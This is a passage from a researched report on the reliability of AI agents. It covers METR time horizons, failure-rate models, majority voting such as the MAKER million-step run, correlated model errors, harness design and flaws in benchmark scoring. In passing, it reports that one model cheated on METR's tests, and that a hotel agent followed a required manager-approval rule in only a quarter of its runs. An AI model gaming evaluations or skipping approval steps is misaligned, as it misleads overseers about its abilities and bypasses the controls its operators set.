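The note also reports that, of the methods compared, using a single β for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison on 26 models and found the shared β better on 11 of 12 measures. Neither result proves that every model has the same β. METR's explanation is that estimating β separately for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit, which could be true even if the models differ.

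Nguyen and Fithian also let a task's difficulty vary more flexibly with human time, and their predictions improved again. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratio between two horizons then depends partly on whether either falls in this range, so it can change even if the model's reliability hasn't.

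Their best model still gives each AI a single ability score, and a higher score raises its odds of success on every task by the same factor. That is close to the capability view. But the model assumes that all AIs are equally consistent from run to run on tasks of the same predicted difficulty, so it can't show whether some are more consistent than others.

This reasoning is also somewhat circular. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, reproduced the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, with the slope held fixed. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, because the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores on them have risen steadily. On either account, the 50% horizon is largely accuracy expressed in more intuitive units, so its growth can't by itself show that reliability has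 kept up.

### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposed a simpler curve in 2025 in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord supposed that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

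chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the earlier step-by-step argument with minutes in place of steps. Every extra h of task length halves the chance of success, so h is a half-life. One measured horizon is then enough to calculate the horizon at any other success rate. The table lists these horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, next to the values from METR's formula with a ratio of five.

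| Required success rate | Ord's constant hazard | METR's formula, ratio of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 19 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a programmer two days may therefore be dependable (failing once in a thousand attempts) only on jobs that take a minute or two. Ord's model still supports the capability view, because doubling h doubles the horizon at every success rate. But in the model, the horizon has to grow a great deal before an agent can do long jobs dependably.

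If the hazard were constant, every model's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR measured ratios between 4.4 and 10.6 for the models in the earlier table. Part of the excess comes from an error that made all of METR's curves slightly too shallow. METR corrected the error in March 2026, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 is still around ten. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard would suggest, given how well they do on long ones.

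In its note, METR tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive, which Gus Hamilton had already applied to the same data. The curve includes Ord's model as a special case but lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. It predicted unseen results about as well as METR's usual curve, so the existing tasks don't show which shape is right.

The evidence is even less conclusive at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The figures in the bottom two rows of the table are extrapolations. With a ratio of ten, METR's formula would give a 99% horizon of 28 seconds.

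### Comparing agents with people

People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for agents. The professionals METR hired averaged about five years of relevant experience, and many of their attempts failed. If METR's curve relating their success rate to task length holds beyond the lengths it tested, they would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks. An agent would then not need to complete half of such tasks to be as dependable as a person.

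Another measure is the longest task at which an agent succeeds at least as often as METR's professionals did. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. Up to late 2025, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. By this standard, agents were becoming reliable much faster than METR's chart suggests.

The result depends heavily on how well the people did. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length almost exactly as slowly as the professionals' did, so the two curves hardly cross, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would have been 35.9 minutes. METR considers its human success rates weak because it did not give people enough incentive to finish. This sensitivity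 to human performance makes the measure poor evidence of whether an agent has caught up with a competent employee.

METR's standard measure depends less on human performance. It uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes tasks look shorter than they would if failures counted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

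People and agents also failed in different ways. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, while the models failed only by submitting wrong answers. An employer knows at once when a worker has given up, but has to check the work to find a wrong answer. Two workers with the same success rate can therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

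Even so, perfection is too strict a standard. METR's note cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Companies cope with that rate by having staff check each other's work, and they could accept a similar rate from an agent whose mistakes were as easy to find.

### What an average over tasks hides

An agent with a given 50% horizon could always succeed on half the tasks of that length and always fail on the other half, or it could have a 50% chance of success on each one. GPT-5 fell between these extremes. Its horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

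If GPT-5 had had an even chance of passing each of these tasks, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. All of a model's runs at a task agreed in 83% of cases, while the usual curve predicts about 60%.

The high agreement is encouraging for anyone deploying agents, but it weakens the argument based on small errors over many steps. If random slips caused most failures, results on the same task would vary more. Many of these failures seem to come from a specific part of the task that the model can't do, and a more capable model might fix them permanently.

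The remaining variation is large on long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her forecasts after seeing the results for Opus 4.6. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

METR has also been running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. In June 2026 METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tests.

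*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. Some call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the improvement METR measured in software may not carry over to work that only an expert can judge.

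### Reliability in everyday research work

Companies have begun to publish success rates from their own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

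*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with METR's trend. METR has not tested every recent model, so Naam estimates the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models on both sides. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

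Together, the OpenAI figures suggest a 50% horizon at least ten times the 80% one, a wider gap than METR found for most models. The tasks agents can complete reliably therefore seem to be much shorter, relative to those they complete half the time, in everyday research than on METR's tests. But some of the gap may exist because some of the companies' tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them.

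### How long does each nine take?

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving software team, described progress in reliability as a "march of nines" on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and Karpathy said that each further nine takes about the same work. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Many people use the remark to argue that dependable agents are far off. The Princeton group also assumes that each nine takes about the same work.

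METR's figures give a rough idea of how long each nine would take. Going from 99% to 99.9% success at a given task length multiplies the odds of success by about ten. Under METR's formula with a ratio of five, this requires the 50% horizon to grow about fifteenfold, or just under four doublings. Each nine would take about 17 months at the doubling time METR measured from 2023 onward, and less than a year at the faster rate from 2024. That is somewhat faster than Karpathy's experience at Tesla.

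With a ratio of ten, which is closer to OpenAI's own work, each additional nine of reliability takes about five and a half doublings, or two years at the rate from 2023. Each nine would take longer if horizons in everyday work are growing as slowly as Naam believes. The capability view therefore depends on both the slope of the curve and how fast the horizon grows, and researchers have measured the slope much less precisely.

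The calculation also assumes that an agent's failure rate on a short task keeps falling toward zero as the model improves. One alternative curve in METR's note caps success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on even the easiest tasks. It predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If agents have such a cap and better models don't raise it, they won't reach 99.9% success, however long their time horizon becomes.

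## The view that reliability must be built around the model

The third view is that reliability is a property of the whole system, of which the model is one part. A company can use a model that makes mistakes if the rest of the system catches them before they do harm. For example, the harness of the hotel agent described earlier could block every room change until a manager's approval is on file, and that rule would apply in every run, whatever the model requested.

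*Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), an essay about coding agents, proposes that whenever an agent makes a mistake, its developers change the system so that the agent can't make that mistake again. The IT services company Cognizant had just taken a small language model through more than a million consecutive steps without an error when it called reliability "a systems challenge, not a model-size race" in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

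Engineers have long built dependable systems out of undependable parts. Computer memory and communication lines corrupt bits all the time, and error-correcting codes fix the errors so well that programmers can usually ignore them. People who hold the third view want to build reliable systems out of unreliable language models in the same way.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a computer could give dependable results even if its components sometimes misfired. The basic method is to send the same input to three identical machines and accept any result that at least two of them give.

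The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose each run of an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the runs fail independently. All three runs succeed with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two succeed with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. Three runs cost three times as much as one but cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five runs would cut it to 0.9%.

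Voting helps only if each run is right more than half the time. If each run succeeds 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the vote counter never fails. Von Neumann couldn't assume this, because he had to build the counter from the same faulty components. If the counter fails with probability ε and each machine with probability η, the error rate after the vote is:

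ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the counters fail 1% of the time, repeated rounds of voting reduce the error rate to about 1% but no lower. When they fail more than one time in six, the output after enough rounds is no better than a coin toss.

To get below the counter's own error rate, von Neumann proposed carrying every signal on a large bundle of wires. The signal meant "yes" if at least 93% of the wires carried a pulse, and "no" if at most 7% did. His example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which went wrong once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, but the scheme proved that a machine could be far more reliable than its parts.

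### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to a language model. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers required every move to be right, so an agent that made one mistake in a thousand moves would have had practically no chance.

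MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call. The prompt leaves out the earlier history, so it stays short throughout the run.

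For each move, the harness collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. The team set k to 3. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, including the position of every disk.

Before counting answers, the harness also discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and requests a new one. A model that writes at length about such a simple move has usually become confused. In the experiment, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand for short replies to about one in ten for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens.

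The researchers chose the model by testing several on a sample of moves and estimating what each would cost over the full puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, made the fewest errors among the commercial models. But GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason first, was accurate enough and much cheaper, and the team estimated it would save thousands of dollars. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the team found its hosting service less dependable than OpenAI's.

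MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. It needed at least three votes on every move, each a separate call to the model, so it made more than three million calls. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes split between several answers are easier to beat.

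If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have received w + k right ones. The probability of any particular sequence of such votes is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The winning sequence is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of w. The same ratio must hold for the two outcomes overall, so:

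chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance that a whole run is right is this figure raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the results for a model that is right on 99% of votes.

| Required lead (k) | Steps decided wrongly | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
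| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 costs a third more and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. With a k of 5, the same model would have a 90% chance of getting through a billion steps. Meyerson and colleagues could use a k of 3 because GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99% of the time. They chose that value to give at least a 95% chance of success. They report one complete run, which confirms that the method can work but is too few to measure how often it does.

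The voting has to happen at every step. If each call made 1,000 moves at once, two replies would count as matching votes only if they agreed on all 1,000. At 99% accuracy per move, fewer than one reply in 20,000 would be entirely right. By the team's formula, a dependable solution would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting at every step.

### Mistakes that every copy shares

All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a misunderstanding that affects every copy. A majority vote among three copies then succeeds about 94% of the time instead of 97.2%, and adding more copies can't raise that above 95%.

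Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software dependable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

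Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one missed a case in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that people working separately may make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification for these errors. They concluded that voting may still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. Some supporters of the technique attacked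 the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In another set of results, covering 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% from random guessing.

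Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mixing the best models on the market is therefore less likely to produce independent votes. Shared errors also make one model less useful for checking another, since the checker tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

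*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit a majority vote. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can miss a correct answer that only a few models give. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak and strong models equal votes, but a vote among equally good models would still fail wherever most of them made the same mistake.

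Repeated runs of one model overlap even more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among votes from the same model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Much of this correlation arises because some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. With enough votes, the model's most common answer to each question wins, so voting succeeds only where that answer is right.

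Voting therefore makes an agent more consistent, but not always more accurate. The hotel agent followed the approval rule in a quarter of its runs. If it took the majority decision of three runs, it would follow the rule only 16% of the time. Under MAKER's voting rule, with a required lead of three votes, the figure would fall below 4%. Voting also could not have helped GPT-5 on the METR tasks that it failed in every run.

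MAKER came close to this problem even on a simple puzzle. One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In some replies, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed an illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had given the same wrong answer 60% of the time on that move, the right answer's chance of winning would have been 23% with k at 3 and 16% with k at 4. More voting makes the error more likely on such a step, and one such step among a million is enough to spoil the run.

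Discarding suspicious replies helped here. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, so that errors overlap less. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different models will help less than one might hope.

Unlike the builders of aircraft software, agent developers can measure whether their systems tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, no experiment can establish that programs fail independently. But agents fail often enough for a company to run several on the same tasks and count the failures they share.

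### Which tasks divide into comparable steps

MAKER also needs a task that divides into small steps whose answers a program can compare. Copying the totals from thousands of invoices into a ledger fits well, because each invoice is a separate step, the answer is a number, and the harness can ask again if two replies differ. Sorting support tickets into categories and checking insurance claims against a list of conditions also fit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends majority voting mainly for classification, where a model picks from a fixed set of answers.

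This method is poorly suited to writing a market report or designing software. Two good reports will differ in almost every sentence, and nobody can list the steps in advance, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out). Their experiment tested only execution, because the prompt supplied the plan.

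Many tasks lie in between. Two correct programs rarely match line by line, but a harness can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, as Knight and Leveson did. A customer-service agent can't plan a conversation in advance, but it can put individual decisions to a vote, such as whether a refund meets the company's policy. The vote has to come before the action, because three agents may each propose a refund but the harness should pay only one.

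A second language model could judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. This would extend voting to more tasks but bring back von Neumann's problem of the faulty counter. MAKER's counter is a few lines of ordinary code and practically never fails, but a model that compares answers will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes limit how reliable the vote can be. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory that fits MAKER's way of checking separate steps. The theory excludes open debate between agents, where an argument can be persuasive and wrong.

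Disagreement can be useful even when nobody can tell which answer is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system where two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs' results differed, the signals turned red. An agent system could likewise stop and call a person whenever two runs disagree, although it would still miss any mistake that both runs made.

Ordinary software can often do the tasks that suit MAKER best. For example, a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. Voting among models is more valuable where each step is small but requires reading something messy, such as a scanned invoice or a customer's letter.

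In a further experiment, the team took a first step toward tasks that nobody has divided in advance. Agents proposed ways to split up a multiplication problem, and other agents voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of the six-digit ones. But arithmetic is a favorable case, because any two people would split up a problem in much the same way.

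### Will better models make the structure unnecessary?

Many developers expect such structures to be short-lived. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost everything developers now put in their harnesses, and that teams who treat a harness as a permanent product will spend a year removing it. The argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge of a problem.

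Supporters of this reply point to companies that have already simplified their harnesses. According to *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, the agent company Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. Vercel, which hosts websites, removed 80% of its agent's tools, after which the agent took fewer steps and responded faster. The essay adds that a single prompt can now do work that required complicated hand-written pipelines in 2024. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, makes a similar case about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's developers designed it for the next model's abilities and gave the model direct access to files and the command line.

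These examples show that structure built to guide a weak model can get in the way of a strong one, but they provide less evidence about structure that limits or checks what the model does. Speed and step count don't measure reliability, and even Claude Code kept permission rules when it stopped asking a person to approve every change. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) does give the skeptics some support on success rates, which differed by at most eight percentage points between three harnesses running the same model.

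By MAKER's formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.99% would cut the required lead from four votes to two and halve the cost of the million-step run. Without voting, the model could make only about one mistake per 100 million steps to have the same 99% chance of success. Better models therefore reduce the need for voting on very long tasks well before they remove it. On short tasks, a single run may soon be good enough.

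Better models are also needed for mistakes that voting can't fix. If every run misreads a policy in the same way, fixing the error takes a model that reads the policy correctly or a check that doesn't depend on the model's reading. The second and third views are therefore less opposed than they look, since voting removes random errors and greater capability can remove some of the shared ones.

Raykar (2025) takes a middle position, advising developers to build the structure today's model needs but make that structure easy to remove. The advice suits voting and step-by-step guidance, which exist only because models make mistakes. It suits the hotel's approval rule less well, because the company would want a manager to approve the change even if the model never made a mistake.

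## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured

The Princeton group bases its view on the finding that reliability scores rose more slowly than accuracy. People who think reliability follows from capability can reply that some of this gap comes from the scores and benchmarks rather than the agents. The way the scores are calculated supports part of that reply.

### What the consistency score measures

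The group's outcome consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is symmetrical around p = 50%, so an agent that fails nine times in ten gets the same score as one that succeeds nine times in ten. The table gives the score for an agent with the same chance of success on every task, next to its chance of succeeding in all five of five runs (pass^5).

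| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

An agent's consistency score stays the same when its success rate rises from 30% to 70%, and drops from 0.64 to 0 when its success rate rises from 10% to 50%. The score is useful for measuring how well someone could predict the next result from earlier ones, but a company that needs the job done every time will learn more from pass^k.

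Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but outcome consistency can't be independent of it for a single task, because the success rate completely determines the score. In Appendix C of the June 2026 version of their paper, they still say that they divide by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", which describes the faulty formula in the first preprint. The corrected formula always divides by 0.25, which makes the score depend on accuracy.

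Over a whole benchmark, the score can vary for a second reason. If a is the agent's average success rate, then:

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × (variance of p between tasks)

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second is larger when an agent's successes are concentrated on certain tasks. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64. The score also depends on the choice of tasks, since every agent would look consistent on a benchmark made up of trivial tasks and impossible ones.

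Subtracting the accuracy term, and dividing by the most that the other term could be, gives a fairer comparison:

adjusted consistency = (outcome consistency − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

An agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest scores 1 on this scale, and an agent with the same chance of passing every task scores 0. The next table applies the adjustment to the group's results on GAIA, a set of web research questions, assuming the published accuracy is an average over the same five runs.

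| Agents on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate agent | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Four agents of similar accuracy | 30–35% | 0.58–0.73 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Fourth most accurate agent | 68.5% | 0.83 or 0.84 | 0.80 or 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.76 |

After the adjustment, the two best agents in the table are clearly ahead of the weaker ones, as the capability view predicts. But the most accurate agent isn't the most consistent, and the four agents of similar accuracy still differ a good deal.

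The group lists its method of separating reliability from capability among the study's limitations. It says the method is one of several possible strategies and may suit some settings better than others.

### Five runs make agents look more consistent

An agent that passes a task half the time has a true consistency of 0 on it. But in five runs it can't pass exactly half, and sometimes it passes all five by luck. With K independent runs, the expected score on a task is:

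expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The extra term is largest for the least consistent agents. With five runs, an agent that passes half the time scores an average of 0.20 instead of 0, while one that passes 90% of the time averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. The term adds nothing to the score of a perfectly consistent agent. With a single run, every agent would score 1.

The correction is simple, because the bias is the same fraction of the missing consistency on every task:

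corrected score = (K × measured score − 1) / (K − 1)

Across the two benchmarks, the models in the Princeton study had average consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. Correcting for the bias lowers the range to between 0.44 and 0.84, so the agents are somewhat less consistent than the study reports. The bias also shrinks the difference between any two agents by a fifth, so the study slightly understates how much consistency has improved from older models to newer ones.

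The variance estimator in the first preprint would have avoided this bias if the group had divided it by 0.25 and left negative task scores as they were.

More runs would also reduce noise. For a task that an agent passes half the time, the corrected score has a standard error of 0.32 after five runs and 0.07 after 20. A benchmark's overall score is steadier because it averages over many tasks, but the group's airline test has only 26. If an agent passes three of five runs on one of those tasks instead of all five, its consistency score for the whole test falls by 0.04.

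### An overall score with little room to rise

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of these are averages of three parts. Outcome consistency is one of those parts, so it makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that raised its outcome consistency from 0.55 to a perfect 1 would gain 0.05 overall.

Resistance to faulty tools and resistance to changed data formats each make up another ninth of the reliability score. Nearly every agent already scores above 0.9 on both, so improving them could add only about 0.02 to its total. Accuracy doesn't include components that start near their maximum, so it can rise quickly more easily.

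One way to put the two on a more equal footing is to compare how much of the distance to a perfect score each upgrade removed. For Google's models, the group's published figures give roughly the following:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Fall in error rate | Fall in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 61% | 38% |
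| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench (airline) | 37% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench (airline) | 53% | 50% |

Reliability still lags well behind capability on GAIA. The lag is smaller on the airline tasks, where it almost disappears for the Flash models. The choice of scale therefore explains much of the apparent gap on the airline tasks, which are more structured, and less of it on GAIA, which involves the open web.

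The equal weights are also open to question. On PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, a reviewer of the study's earlier, 14-model version points out that a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users might feel the opposite. The reviewer also asks whether the twelve metrics are correlated and recommends checking this across the tested models. If agents that score well on one metric tend to score well on another, the total counts the same strength twice.

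Some of the individual scores make strong agents look better than a customer would find them. Robustness is a ratio of success rates, so an agent whose success rate falls from 95% to 90% when users reword their requests still scores about 0.95, even though it fails twice as often. For a business that loses money on each failure, the doubled failure rate matters more than the robustness score.

The safety score depends on a second language model, GPT-4o, which rates each error from 0 to 10. The group's instructions to GPT-4o define 6 to 8 as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example. But when converting the ratings into scores, the group treats ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, which halves the weight of such errors. Errors defined as medium in the instructions count as low. If the scoring used the same labels as the instructions, the published safety scores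 would be lower. PREreview's reviewer raises the more basic problem that nobody has established how reliable the judging model is.

### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks themselves contain mistakes. In *Saber*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions in the 24 airline tasks that the Princeton group left out of its main results. The Princeton group also compared agents on all 50 tasks and on the clean set of 26.

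Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy substantially. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Errors in the answer key can make an agent look more consistent but less predictable. Suppose an agent solves every task 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. On tasks with correct answer keys, its consistency is 0.64 and its predictability is 0.91. Now add 24 tasks with wrong keys, so that the grader fails the agent every time. On those tasks, the agent appears perfectly consistent, because it always gets the same result, and badly overconfident, because it states 90% confidence and is always marked wrong.

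| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 clean tasks | 90% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| All 50 tasks | 47% | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Wrong answer keys therefore make agents look less capable and less aware of their own limits than they are, but they can also hide inconsistency. Ambiguous instructions may lower measured consistency, since an agent can read them one way in one run and another way in the next. The two effects may partly cancel, which would explain why cleaning the benchmark did not move consistency in a steady direction. Either way, faulty tasks can't explain the low consistency the group found, because it used the clean set for that measurement.

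Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in tests of language models that were not acting as agents. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. Some of the apparent errors that kept the best models a few points short of a perfect score were mistakes in the answer key, but these had been hiding real failures. The leading models of the time still got some elementary math word problems wrong.

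### Two benchmarks and one harness for each

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA and τ-bench cover a narrow range of what agents do. The PREreview reviewer notes that both are general-purpose tests and that medicine, law and finance have stricter requirements and their own kinds of failure.

Neither benchmark keeps conditions exactly the same between runs. GAIA agents search the live web, where pages and search results can change. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time. Some of the variation that the group attributes to agents probably comes from these differences. A customer would still experience that variation, but a better model couldn't remove its causes.

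The study used only one harness per benchmark, which may also have favored some models over others. The Princeton group ran OpenAI's models through the company's older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's newer Responses interface can carry a model's reasoning over from one tool call to the next, so using the older one may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models. The group also stopped each GAIA run after ten minutes and each airline run after five, so a slow server could have turned a success into a failure. The group plans to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, harnesses that people use for real work.

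### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 easy questions to try to measure reliability with fewer of these complications. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of the "reliability floor". Each item is a single question, answered without tools or a harness, so the results reflect the model alone.

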